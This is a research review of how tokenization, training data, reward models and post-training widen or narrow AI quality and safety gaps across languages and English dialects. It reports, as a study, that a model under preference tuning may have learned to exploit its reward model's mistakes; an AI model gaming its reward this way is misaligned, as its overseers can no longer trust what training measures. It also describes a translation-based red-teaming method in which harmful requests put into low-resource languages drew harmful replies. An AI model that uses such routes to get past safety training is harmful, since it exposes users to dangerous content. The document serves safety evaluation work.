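Counting in tokens adds another inequality. To build a typical tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, developers start with single bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. If the sample is mostly English, "t" and "h" merge early, then "th" and "e", and common English words end up as single tokens. Words in a script that is rare in the sample stay in pieces. They also start with more pieces, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for an Arabic letter and three for a Bengali one, so a six-letter Bengali word takes 18 tokens if none of its bytes merge.

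Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2023 in which users of non-Latin scripts paid up to 5.6 times as much for equivalent exchanges. Higher token counts also reduce how much text a model can read at once. If an English page takes 500 tokens, a model with room for 100,000 tokens can read 200 English pages, but only about 36 pages in a language that needs 5.6 times as many tokens. Larger vocabularies should reduce this penalty, and the one that Oepen and colleagues used for their counts has 256,000 entries. Nayeem and Rafiei found a milder gap within English, where American forms generally take fewer tokens than British ones.

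Token counts therefore overstate the amount of text in languages that tokenizers handle inefficiently. If the same sentence takes three times as many tokens in one language as in another, a corpus in the first language looks three times as large as a corpus with the same content in the second. As a result, token shares slightly understate English's lead.

### Example answers

The best-known audit of SFT data is Ryan and colleagues' count of the languages in two open datasets from 2023. Tülu 2, a predecessor of Tülu 3, was 86.9% English, and UltraChat was 99.9% English. Some of the figures they label as percentages are actually fractions, so the counts are safer to use. Tülu 2 had 71 examples in Bengali out of about 1.32 million (0.0054%). UltraChat had 876 in Spanish (0.06%), 4 in Korean and none in Bengali.

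Tülu 2's developers meant it to be an English dataset. Of the non-English examples that Ryan and colleagues traced to a source, 83% came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, so the mix of languages in Tülu 2 partly reflects who used ChatGPT and chose to share their conversations. The dataset has 23,293 examples in Korean and 12,270 in German, although German has about seven times as many web pages as Korean. This looks like one step of the proposed loop, with the users of one chatbot supplying training examples for the next, but it is only one step and it was accidental.

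Developers who set out to cover many languages get very different numbers. The Aya dataset has 204,000 human-written pairs of requests and answers in 65 languages, according to *BYOL* (2026). From it, *LangGPS* (2025) selected 97,696 pairs, including 3,944 in English, 1,534 in Bengali and only 241 in German. That is more than 20 times as many Bengali examples as in Tülu 2, from a set less than a tenth of the size, so the scarcity of Bengali in Tülu 2 was avoidable. But Aya also has few examples in some languages. It has 688 in Chichewa, a language of southern Africa, and *BYOL* had to add machine translations to get enough.

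Translation is a common way to fill such gaps. *VFA* (2026) describes how Bactrian-X was built by translating English requests into 51 languages and having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer them. Every request began in English and one American company's model wrote all the answers in the other languages, though the dataset would look almost perfectly balanced in a count by language. The practice continues in *Multi-SFT* (2026), a multilingual dataset from October that also starts from English sources.

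Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 safety datasets language by language, in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that some text described as native-authored had been machine-translated from English. Some supposedly separate datasets reused the same raw text. No dataset had native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. One project put Hausa and Swahili through the same steps, but part of the Hausa text fell below the project's standard for translation quality, while the Swahili text passed comfortably. Since the procedure was the same, the cause was probably a translation system that was worse at Hausa rather than carelessness.

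### Judgements of answers

Annotators are harder to count than text because developers rarely describe them. The InstructGPT paper reported who its annotators were, but Ryan and colleagues note that most human-written preference datasets since then lack this information.

One exception is Community Alignment, the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Its 3,603 annotators lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and half made at least 67 comparisons. Five countries is a lot for a dataset of this kind, though the smaller PRISM dataset drew on 75. None of the five is in Africa or the Middle East.

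The annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At those rates, if each comparison takes five minutes, 10,000 comparisons in a new language would take about 830 hours and cost between $23,000 and $75,000 in pay, plus the fixed cost of adding the language. Pay on that scale is small for a large developer, so if a language with tens of millions of speakers has no preference data, annotators' pay is probably not the main obstacle.

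Developers can also learn from volunteers, such as visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection associated with the site. English accounted for 76% of the conversations, but an estimated 26% of internet users. The sample contained one conversation each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian, whereas a sample that matched internet users would have contained about 31, 29 and 26 respectively. Some speakers of underrepresented languages may have written in English. Their judgements would then count as feedback on English answers, even though they were not native English speakers.

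The judge is often another model. This was true of three of the four chat models in Ryan and colleagues' study, but nobody has a reliable figure for the industry. The case for model judges is that they are cheap and mostly agree with people. In *TaP* (2025), models agreed with human annotators around 80% of the time, and 90% at best, while the humans agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. But the models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Replacing a panel of people with a panel of models therefore removes some of the disagreement, and on questions of norms, that disagreement may be what a developer needs to know about.

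Good average agreement also doesn't show that a judge is reliable in every language. Burkert and colleagues note that model judges are least reliable in low-resource languages, so in their translation test each model translates an English sentence into the other language and back, and the judge only has to compare two English sentences. No similar workaround is available for judging whether a reply in Kinyarwanda is polite.

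### Research on safety

Published research also gives a rough indication of which languages get attention. Lucas and colleagues screened 3,100 records and selected 207 studies of language-model safety. Only 18 of these (8.7%) meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages, while the rest dealt only or mainly with English and other high-resource languages.

The search covered only papers written in English. Lucas and colleagues think this makes 8.7% an overestimate, but it could easily be an underestimate, since a paper written in Indonesian seems more likely than an English one to test Indonesian or Javanese. Counting papers also gives a small pilot the same weight as a large multilingual dataset. Neither problem seems big enough to overturn a ratio of more than ten to one.

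Coverage looks better if one counts languages instead of studies. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) looked at 242 multilingual test sets of all kinds and found that 65% of the languages in them belonged to resource classes 0 and 1. But high-resource languages are still tested in more depth, and 35% of the test sets are translations from English. A language can be counted because of a single translated test.

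### Is post-training data more concentrated?

The gap between English and other languages varies by language. The table gives the number of English documents or examples for every one in each of three other languages.

| Collection | French | Japanese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, March 2026 | 9 | 7 | 37 |
| FineWeb and FineWeb2 | 67 | 60 | 240 |
| Tülu 2 (SFT) | 37 | 55 | 305 |
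| UltraChat (SFT) | 4,100 | 162,000 | 486,000 |

Tülu 2 is far more English than the raw web, but about as English as FineWeb and FineWeb2, the filtered text that developers might use for pretraining. (The FineWeb ratios are somewhat too high, because the English part also keeps copies of a page from different crawls.) The most direct comparison is with the pretraining data of Llama 2, the model that Tülu 2's developers started from. That data was 89.7% English, slightly more than the SFT data. UltraChat is far more concentrated than any of the pretraining collections, and Aya is far less concentrated. Post-training data is therefore more English than pretraining data for some widely used datasets, but not for all of them.

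Within English, Nayeem and Rafiei counted 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as different spellings of the same word, in six pretraining corpora and 21 post-training datasets. All 27 favoured American English. In C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, the American form had a 75% share for spelling and 67% for vocabulary. The SFT datasets, at about 75%, look similar to the web or slightly more American, but the comparison is inexact because their figure pools spelling and vocabulary. The share rises to 81% in the datasets for preferences, reward models and safety, which means more than four American forms for each British one, up from about three. This is consistent with the later steps drawing on a narrower group of people and models, although a few large datasets supply most of the count.

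What developers publish may also differ from what they use. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) examined datasets of all kinds on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. It estimates that English speakers are 18.5% of the world's speakers, while English-only datasets make up 57% of the total volume and 79% of all downloads to date. In November 2025, their share of downloads was lower, at 68%, and datasets combining English with other languages had 20%, compared with 12% over the site's whole history. On this measure, developers' choices were becoming less concentrated, the opposite of what a runaway loop would produce. But one month is a short period, and many of the multilingual datasets may be translations from English.

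Even complete counts of training data would not show how much the imbalance matters. Having only seventy-one Bengali examples might harm Bengali speakers badly, or hardly at all if enough skill transfers from the million English examples.

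## Experiments on skill and safety before and after post-training

The first direct test of how post-training changes safety gaps between languages came from *The Language Barrier*.

The researchers started with GPT-4, which outsiders can test only in its finished form. They took a published set of harmful requests in English, translated them into other languages with a model called NLLB-1.3B, and translated the replies back into English. GPT-4 then classified each reply as irrelevant, harmful or harmless. A harmless reply recognises the harmful intent and refuses. The following rate is the share of all replies that are relevant to the request, so a refusal counts as following. The harmful rate is the share of those relevant replies that are harmful.

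In nine high-resource languages, including Chinese, Russian and Turkish, GPT-4's harmful rate was at most 2% and its following rate at least 98%. In nine low-resource languages, including Hausa, Javanese and Urdu, the harmful rate ranged from 25% to 38% and the following rate from 65% to 82%. (The low-resource rates average 30% and 74%, although the paper's text gives 35% and 80%.) The gap could have arisen at any stage of training.

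### Llama 2 before and after post-training

The researchers then compared the base and Chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu).

| Measure | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following rate, base | 33.0% | 24.8% | 8.2 | 1.5 |
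| Following rate, Chat | 90.8% | 36.8% | 54.0 | 17 |
| Harmful rate, base | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Harmful rate, Chat | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 | 2.4 |

The last column divides the larger odds by the smaller. The odds of a relevant reply rose from about 0.49 (33.0/67.0) to about 9.9 (90.8/9.2) in the high-resource languages, but only from 0.33 to 0.58 in the low-resource languages. The odds in the high-resource languages were therefore 1.5 times those in the low-resource languages before post-training and 17 times afterwards.

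The following rate rose 2.8-fold for high-resource languages and 1.5-fold for low-resource languages. Learning the format of a conversation can make an old gap look new, but that alone should have raised both rates by about the same factor, so post-training seems to have amplified the gap.

The harmful rate fell by 41.8 percentage points in the high-resource languages and 23.4 in the low-resource ones. The paper gives the first figure as 44.8. All three of its high-resource reductions are 3.0 points too large, apparently because it subtracts from the low-resource starting rate of 80.4% instead of the high-resource rate of 77.4%. Correcting this narrows the gap slightly but doesn't change the conclusion.

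The harmful rate ignores irrelevant replies, but multiplying the averages of the two measures gives a rough breakdown of all replies. Correct refusals rose from about 7% to 58% of replies in the high-resource languages, but only from 5% to 16% in the low-resource ones. About 32% of the Chat model's replies were harmful in high-resource languages, compared with 21% in low-resource ones. So someone who wrote to Llama 2 Chat in Igbo was less likely to get a harmful reply than someone who wrote in French, because most replies in the low-resource languages were irrelevant. The low-resource results reflect failures of both safety training and basic skill, and a model that was better at Igbo but had the same safety training could be more dangerous.

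### Equal amounts of data in every language

Meta didn't publish the mix of languages in Llama 2 Chat's post-training data. The low-resource languages may have gained little because they had few examples, or because the base model was too weak in them to learn from examples. To separate these explanations, the researchers did their own post-training with equal amounts of data in each language. They translated HH-RLHF, an English dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, into the other nine languages. They used the combined data for SFT, trained a reward model on the translated comparisons, and then ran reinforcement learning starting from the SFT model.

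| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| After SFT | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |

SFT on equal amounts of data reduced the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 in the low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning then undid nearly half of this improvement in the high-resource languages and three quarters of it in the low-resource ones. Following rates barely changed at either step, because the training data covered only safety.

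The researchers also tried SFT in one language at a time. Training on a high-resource language made answers safer only in high-resource languages. Training on a low-resource language didn't help either group.

The reward model offers a partial explanation. When shown a better and a worse answer, it scored the better one higher 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

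During reinforcement learning, each comparison that the reward model gets right pushes the language model towards better answers and each mistake pushes it away. If the reward model is right with probability $p$ and all pushes are equally strong, the average push is proportional to

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1.$$

At 63.3% accuracy, 1,000 comparisons push the language model in the right direction 633 times and in the wrong direction 367 times, a net gain of 266. At 49.4%, the net result is a loss of 12, which is effectively zero. More comparisons don't help at that accuracy, because mistakes accumulate as fast as correct judgements. Training still changes the model, and if the scores happen to depend on something else, such as answer length, it will push the model towards that instead.

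This doesn't explain everything, since the harmful rate also rose in the high-resource languages, where the reward model was better than chance. Training updates differ in strength, so a few confident mistakes by the reward model can outweigh many weak correct judgements. The reinforcement learning worked badly across languages, so this run is little help in predicting how a successful one would affect the gap.

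### Reward models in more languages

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated an English test of reward models into 23 languages with Google Translate for *M-RewardBench* and removed badly translated items. The tested models' average accuracy was better than a coin flip in every language, ranging from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. By the formula above, the useful signal would be about 1.5 times as strong in Portuguese as in Arabic, but far from zero in both.

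General chat models acting as judges scored about 3 points lower on average in the other languages than in English, while dedicated reward models and models trained with DPO scored more than 8 points lower. GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge overall, scored between 82% and 85% in every language. A developer that uses a strong chat model as its judge may therefore have a fairly even reward signal across these 23 languages, but they include none of the five low-resource languages in the Llama 2 experiment.

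*RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested two reward models on three datasets translated into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four low-resource languages of India. The 24 results ranged from 44% to 63% and averaged 53%. Because the researchers curated the translations by hand, these results are useful independent support for the coin-flip result in *The Language Barrier*, which relied entirely on machine translation.

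They then improved the scores without retraining the reward models. A retrieval program chose examples of good and bad answers from better-resourced Indian languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, and placed them before the answer to be scored. Average accuracy rose to 65%, slightly above that of the reward model in *The Language Barrier* in high-resource languages. The reward models must already have had some of the knowledge they needed but could not use it without the examples. However, the retrieval program needed labelled examples in the low-resource languages. The study also measured only the accuracy of the scores, and nobody has shown that a chat model trained on them would be safer in Santali.

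In *The Hidden Space of Safety*, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) fed toxic and non-toxic sentences in English, Hindi, Chinese and German to seven language models, in most cases both before and after post-training. They measured how far apart the two kinds of sentence lay in the models' internal representations and found substantial differences between high-resource and low-resource languages. This measure works even on base models that can't hold a conversation, but a model can separate the two kinds of text internally and still give a harmful answer.

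### Whether pretraining is the cause

*The Language Barrier* suggests that the problem probably begins in pretraining, because equal amounts of post-training data still produced unequal results. Lucas and colleagues develop this into what they call a pre-training bottleneck. On their account, a model that has seen too little Hausa can't tell good Hausa answers from bad ones, so its reward model scores them at random and RLHF gets no useful signal. If this is right, money spent on Hausa feedback will achieve little until developers improve pretraining.

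Even if this is true, post-training still widened the gap. Llama 2's rates of harmful responses were nearly equal across languages before post-training and far apart afterwards. The bottleneck would explain why the same training helped some languages more than others.

The main rival explanation is bad translation. The ten languages had equal numbers of examples, but the quality of the translations surely varied. If NLLB turned both a careful refusal and a harmful answer into similar nonsense in Kamba, a reward model would score them at random even if it handled Kamba perfectly. Training on nonsense would also not help, and the researchers saw no benefit when they trained on one low-resource language at a time.

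Translation can explain only part of the difference in following rates, however. In the GPT-4 test, the researchers used the same translation model and the same source of requests, and GPT-4's following rate averaged 71% in the five low-resource languages. At least that share of exchanges must have survived translation well enough for GPT-4 to respond sensibly. Suppose that all of its failures were due to translation, and that Llama 2 Chat failed on the same items. Llama's following rate on the rest would be 36.8/71.4, or about 52%, which is still far below the 91% it achieved in high-resource languages. On this estimate, translation accounts for at most 15 points of the 54-point gap. (The limit is not strict, because GPT-4 may understand garbled text that defeats Llama 2.)

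Bad translation is harder to rule out as the reason the training runs failed. Gureja and colleagues found that switching from a larger version of NLLB to Google Translate raised reward-model accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, against a 13.9-point gap between high-resource and low-resource languages in *The Language Barrier*. But the languages they tested are much easier to translate than Kamba, and they retranslated only the test, whereas the reward model in *The Language Barrier* also learned from translations. Badly translated training data could plausibly explain much of that model's failure.

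The researchers ran a better test of the pretraining explanation by repeating their SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pretraining. The harmful rate was 55.0% in high-resource languages and 68.2% in low-resource ones. Both rates were 2.4 points lower than without the extra pretraining, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. *The Language Barrier* presents this as support for its explanation, but if scarce pretraining text caused the gap, more text should have helped the low-resource languages most. Perhaps ALMA's extra training included too little text in those languages to narrow the gap.

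The mix of languages in post-training also seems to matter when pretraining stays the same. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) found across 220 SFT runs that adding more languages generally helped low-resource languages most, while performance in high-resource ones levelled off. The tasks were mathematics and calling software tools, so the result may not carry over to safety.

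Lucas and colleagues cite several works in support of the bottleneck, but their main figures come from *The Language Barrier*, and some of the citations are wrong:

- They credit reward-model accuracy of 49–50% in low-resource languages partly to *M-RewardBench*, whose lowest language average was 62.8%.
- They credit a 2.4-point improvement from multilingual RLHF to a separate paper on preference training. The figure matches the result for Llama 2 in *The Language Barrier*.
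- They describe harmful answers by GPT-5 in Javanese and cite *The Language Barrier*, which tested GPT-4 and came out before GPT-5 existed.
- They give GPT-4's harmful rate as 1% in English, but English was not one of the languages in that test.

They also repeat the high-resource reductions that are 3 points too large, and conclude that the disparity widens as training methods become more sophisticated. They measure the disparity as the reduction in high-resource languages divided by the reduction in low-resource ones. After correction, this ratio is 1.8 for Llama 2 Chat, 2.0 for SFT on the translated data and 4.8 with reinforcement learning added. However, the remaining gap in harmful rates narrows across the three, from 21.4 points to 13.2 and then 12.0. The ratio for reinforcement learning is high because the reduction in low-resource languages is very small.

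As a remedy, Lucas and colleagues recommend "safety context distillation" during pretraining and cite a 78–89% reduction in harm. But that figure comes from a 2024 paper on the Aya model, whose developers applied the technique during fine-tuning. The result is therefore evidence that well-designed post-training can make a multilingual model much safer, which counts against a strict bottleneck.

Weak pretraining very likely contributes to the gap, since a model can't follow requests in a language it barely knows. The stronger claim, that post-training can't fix much until pretraining improves, rests mostly on one small model and machine-translated data. Lucas and colleagues say the key figures need to be replicated in more languages. Better tests would also help, since Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority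 World* and found that most suit high-resource, English-dominant settings.

### Dialects of English

Dialects let researchers study unequal effects without translation. Ryan and colleagues used recordings of a word game played by pairs of American, Indian and Nigerian English speakers. One player gives hints about a secret word without using forbidden words, and the other guesses. The researchers gave a language model the transcript up to the correct guess and asked it to name the word.

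The base models were almost equally bad in all three dialects, with about 5% accuracy for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. Post-training widened the gap between dialects from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1. Most of the change came from SFT. The table shows how many points of accuracy two SFT procedures added to the same Mistral base model.

| SFT model | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
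|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 15.2 | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| OpenChat | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.3 |

Preference tuning had much smaller effects. It significantly improved American English accuracy in Zephyr, which starts from Mistral SFT, but produced no significant change in Starling, which starts from OpenChat.

All three groups gained in absolute terms, but the low starting point makes amplification hard to establish. If Mistral started at 8% in each dialect, Mistral SFT would have reached about 37% for American English and 23% for Indian English, a ratio of 1.6. The base model could already have had this ratio, hidden by its inability to play the game. American accuracy of 8% would then correspond to Indian accuracy of 5%, a gap of only 3 points. With 500 transcripts per dialect, chance alone could move the measured gap by about that much, so it would be easy to miss. The transcripts also come from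 different people playing different games, and Indian players may have used hints that depend on local knowledge. SFT probably widened the gap, but 17.1 points is likely an overestimate of how much.

Lucas and colleagues tested 20 safety classifiers, which decide whether a piece of text is harmful, on 50 English dialects. With no extra training, the strongest classifier was right 82.8% of the time on standard American English and 67.1% on average across the dialects, a gap of 15.7 points. Its worst result was 55.6%, on White Zimbabwean English. Showing the classifiers eight examples reduced the average gap to 1.8 points, but mainly by lowering accuracy on standard American English to 67.7%.

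SFT on examples that included the dialects worked far better, raising accuracy to 97.4% and cutting the average gap to at most 0.2 points. But for six groups, including speakers of African American, Jamaican and Nigerian English, the rate at which the classifiers missed harmful text still differed by about 6 points. Lucas and colleagues see this remaining difference as evidence for the pretraining bottleneck. They may be right, but because SFT removed nearly all of the average gap, the results are better evidence that targeted post-training works when a model already knows a closely related dialect. It is unclear whether the same would work for Kamba.

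Dialect gaps also vary a lot in size between systems. The benchmark *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, White and colleagues, 2026) tested disinformation classifiers. One multilingual model averaged 97.2% across 2,450 pairs of dialects on F1, a score that reflects both false alarms and missed cases, while some other models failed on dialect text. *EnDive* found that seven chat models did consistently worse on five other dialects than on standard American English.

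### Reading and question answering

Ryan and colleagues also tested whether post-training mostly in English harms a model's performance in other languages. They used two tests in English, Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. In one, the model answers multiple-choice questions about a short passage. In the other, it has to search a paragraph for the answer to a question.

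On the multiple-choice test, the models improved significantly in most languages and got significantly worse in none. On the other test, Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four chat models lost accuracy in Bengali, by 12.7 points for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7 for Zephyr, 8.2 for Tülu 2 and 0.8 for Starling.

Starling and Zephyr both started from Mistral, so differences in pretraining can't explain why Starling improved in most languages while Zephyr declined. Ryan and colleagues point to the SFT data. Zephyr was trained on UltraChat, which is almost entirely English, while Starling's data overlapped with the more multilingual sources behind Tülu 2. This is fairly good evidence that a modest amount of text in other languages protects against losses, though the two models also differ in other ways, such as in their preference tuning.

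The same explanation works less well for Bengali. Tülu 2's SFT data had very few Bengali examples, but Arabic, Finnish, Swahili and Telugu are not among its ten most common languages either, and Ryan and colleagues single out only Bengali as getting worse in every model. Something besides the number of examples must have mattered. The gains in the other languages benefit their speakers, but they don't show that any gap narrowed, since English often improved too.

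### Grammar in 101 languages

These experiments used models from 2023. The broadest recent comparison, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026), tested base and post-trained models from six families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, in 101 languages. Each test item is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The points system acts as a guide" and the same sentence with "act". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so base models can do well too.

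Post-training made the models worse at this. For the largest model in each family, average accuracy fell from 97.85% to 94.51% in the seven languages with the most web text, and from 65.31% to 62.53% in the 36 with the least, which include ancient languages such as Gothic and Hittite. Guessing would give 50%. The gap between the two groups narrowed slightly in percentage points, from 32.54 to 31.98, but the languages with the least text lost a larger share of their accuracy above chance (18%, compared with 7%).

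| Comparison of the two groups | Base | Post-trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 32.5 points | 32.0 points | about the same |
| Ratio of accuracy above chance | 3.1 | 3.6 | wider |
| Ratio of error rates | 16 | 6.8 | narrower |
| Difference in log-odds | 3.19 | 2.33 | narrower |

Chen and Jumelet emphasise accuracy above chance and conclude that low-resource languages are harmed most. Calculated from the averages, those languages lost 18% of their accuracy above chance, while the best-resourced ones lost 7%. This is a reasonable measure of lost knowledge. But the gap in raw accuracy persisted, and the number of errors more than doubled in the best-resourced languages while rising by only 8% in the low-resource ones.

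Chen and Jumelet's analysis of individual sentences is stronger evidence of unequal damage. Post-trained models mostly lost items on which the base model had only weakly preferred the right sentence, and such items could be more common in low-resource languages. So they compared items on which the base model's preference was equally strong, and accounted for features such as the distance between subject and verb. In every model family, the odds of losing an item were still 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the least-resourced group of languages as in the best-resourced group.

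The comparison is flawed, though, because Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain sentences and post-trained models on the same sentences inside a chat format. The format may account for some of the apparent loss, and it might also disrupt low-resource languages more. When they instead asked the models directly which sentence was grammatical, average accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.6%. The test also covers only the agreement of verbs and participles with their subjects, and a model slightly worse at this could still be much more useful.

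Average accuracy across all 101 languages fell after post-training by about 9 points in Gemma 4 but only 1 point in Qwen 3.5, although their base models were similarly good. If training caused this difference, and not the chat format, a large loss is avoidable. Neither company has published enough about its post-training for outsiders to tell what Qwen's developers did differently.

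## Experiments on transfer from one language to others

Cross-lingual transfer is the strongest evidence that gaps between languages need not widen, since post-training in one language often improves answers in others. But transfer narrows a language's gap with English only if that language gains more than English does. If English gains 20 points and Turkish gains 15, the model improves for Turkish speakers but the gap widens by 5 points.

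### What carries over

The usual explanation for transfer is the partly shared internal space into which models map different languages. A reward model is typically a language model with a final step that turns its internal state into a score, such as $r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)$. Here $h$ is a list of numbers representing the request and the answer, and $w$ is a list of weights learned from people's comparisons. Suppose that a Spanish answer produces the same $h$ as its English translation, plus a fixed shift $s$ that marks the language as Spanish. The shift cancels when the reward model compares two Spanish answers:

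$$w\cdot(h_1+s)-w\cdot(h_2+s)=w\cdot h_1-w\cdot h_2.$$

So a reward model trained only in English could rank Spanish answers correctly even if it scored all of them too low. Preference tuning needs only the ranking. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) use this argument in *CroCo* to justify tuning models in many languages with an English-trained reward model.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) offers some support. In its experiments, a simple classifier used a model's internal activations to tell preferred from rejected answers, with 65–69% accuracy in each of seven languages, including German, Chinese and Japanese. When the task was recognising sentiment in African languages, accuracy was above 70% for most but only 58–60% for Amharic, which has its own script.

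Vocabulary and local facts are less likely to carry over. English examples about malaria can teach a model to ask about symptoms before giving advice, but they don't contain the Hausa words for those symptoms or Nigeria's treatment guidelines. Nor would they teach a model that passengers should politely refuse an Iranian taxi driver's offer of a free ride. But English norms may carry over too easily.

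### Preference tuning in 23 languages

Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, varied the languages in the preference data while keeping the starting model the same. That model was Cohere's 8-billion-parameter Aya 23, which had gone through pretraining and SFT in 23 languages but not preference tuning.

The researchers translated about 50,000 English requests from ShareGPT into the other 22 languages. For each translated request, one Cohere model answered directly in that language, while a second, mainly English model answered in English and a program translated the result. A reward model then picked the better answer, rejecting the translated one 91% of the time. Aya may therefore have learned from these pairs largely to avoid the stilted style of translations.

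The study tested DPO on these fixed pairs against RLOO, a form of RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo compared each tuned model's answers with the original model's on 200 requests per language. The table gives the tuned model's wins minus losses, in percentage points, after training on 50,000 requests.

| Languages in the preference data | Method | English | Languages left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | DPO | 18.5 | 2.0 |
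| English only | RLOO | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Five languages | DPO | 22.0 | 3.8 |
| Five languages | RLOO | 25.0 | 19.4 |

The five training languages were English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. After RLOO on these, the tuned model won 54.9% of comparisons in the other 18 languages and lost 35.5%, a margin of about 19 points. The reported averages imply a margin of about 16 points in the five training languages, so the other 18 did at least as well. Spreading the same number of requests over five languages also helped those 18 far more than using English alone.

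DPO on English data improved English much more than the other languages, while RLOO improved all the languages by similar amounts. With 200 requests, chance could move the English margin by about 13 points either way, so the small difference under RLOO could be due to chance, but the large one under DPO is probably real. The margins measure each language's improvement over its own starting point, so equal margins don't guarantee that the gap in quality between languages stayed the same.

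Training on all 23 languages with the same total amount of data gave RLOO a margin of 16 points both in English and on average. Increasing the data to 230,000 requests didn't widen the margin, and the model got worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which it would have more chances to do with more languages.

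The main limitation is that Aya had already been trained on all 23 languages, so the ones left out were missing only from the last stage of training. The test also excluded requests with cultural or geographic references, so it could not show whether local facts or norms had transferred.

### Reward models trained in English

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, asked whether English comparisons could replace comparisons in other languages. They machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then trained a separate reward model on each version with each of two 3-billion-parameter base models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. On a translated test, the English-trained reward models were more accurate than the target-language ones for all four languages and both base models, by 4.0 points on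 average.

Most of this advantage came from reasoning questions, which include mathematics and code. The English-trained models led by an average of 11.7 points on these questions and 1.5 points on the rest of the test. The Chinese-trained models were 11 to 14 points better on ordinary chat in Chinese.

Hong and colleagues argue that training in English does less damage to the shared representations. They fed the reward models the same passages in five languages and found that the internal states stayed closest to the base model's after training in English. After training in Korean, different languages became harder to tell apart. But bad translation could also explain the result, because only the target-language models learned from translated data, and translating a computer program can easily break it. The experiment shows that original English comparisons are better than machine translations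 of them, though real Korean judgements of Korean answers might be better still.

*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) compares a scoring method derived from an English-tuned model with a reward model trained on real multilingual data from Chatbot Arena. The scoring method was more accurate on average across English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. However, English also dominates the Chatbot Arena data, so the experiment doesn't test the method against a large set of judgements by native speakers of the other languages.

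English-trained reward models also tend to work best in English. Hong and colleagues tested one, ArmoRM, which scored 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. By the formula $2p-1$, where $p$ is the reward model's accuracy, ArmoRM's useful training signal is about half as strong in Chinese as in English.

Newer base models seem to help with transfer. The reward model in *CroCo* was built on Qwen 3 and trained only on English comparisons, and it averaged 88.2% across 23 languages. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott had a chat model write 64 answers to each request, used the reward model to pick better and worse ones, and then ran DPO on the pairs. The table shows how often the tuned version of one model, EuroLLM-9B, beat the original.

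| Judge | English | Average of six other European languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| Magistral | 56.9% | 53.7% |

The other languages gained slightly more according to one judge and slightly less according to the other. Qwen 3.6 did better on a standard test of judges, but it belongs to the same family as the reward model's base model and may share the reward model's preferences. Neither result suggests a large change in the gap.

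### Why some reward models do no better than chance

These results seem to clash with the earlier findings of chance-level accuracy, but the studies tested very different languages.

| Study | Training comparisons | Languages tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | English | Spanish, Italian, Korean, Chinese | 70–79% |
| Ghosal and colleagues | High-resource languages | Bodo, Santali, Manipuri, Odia | 53% on average |
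| *The Language Barrier* | Translations into ten languages | Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian, Urdu | 49% on average |

The proposed pretraining bottleneck would explain the difference. If the base model can't map Kamba into the shared space, $h$ contains little information about the quality of an answer, and no choice of $w$ can fix that. The Llama 2 model in *The Language Barrier* was pretrained mostly on English, whereas Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 had more multilingual pretraining. Hong and colleagues also found that tokens from English and the other four languages had internal representations of similar size in those two newer models, but not in two models pretrained mostly on English.

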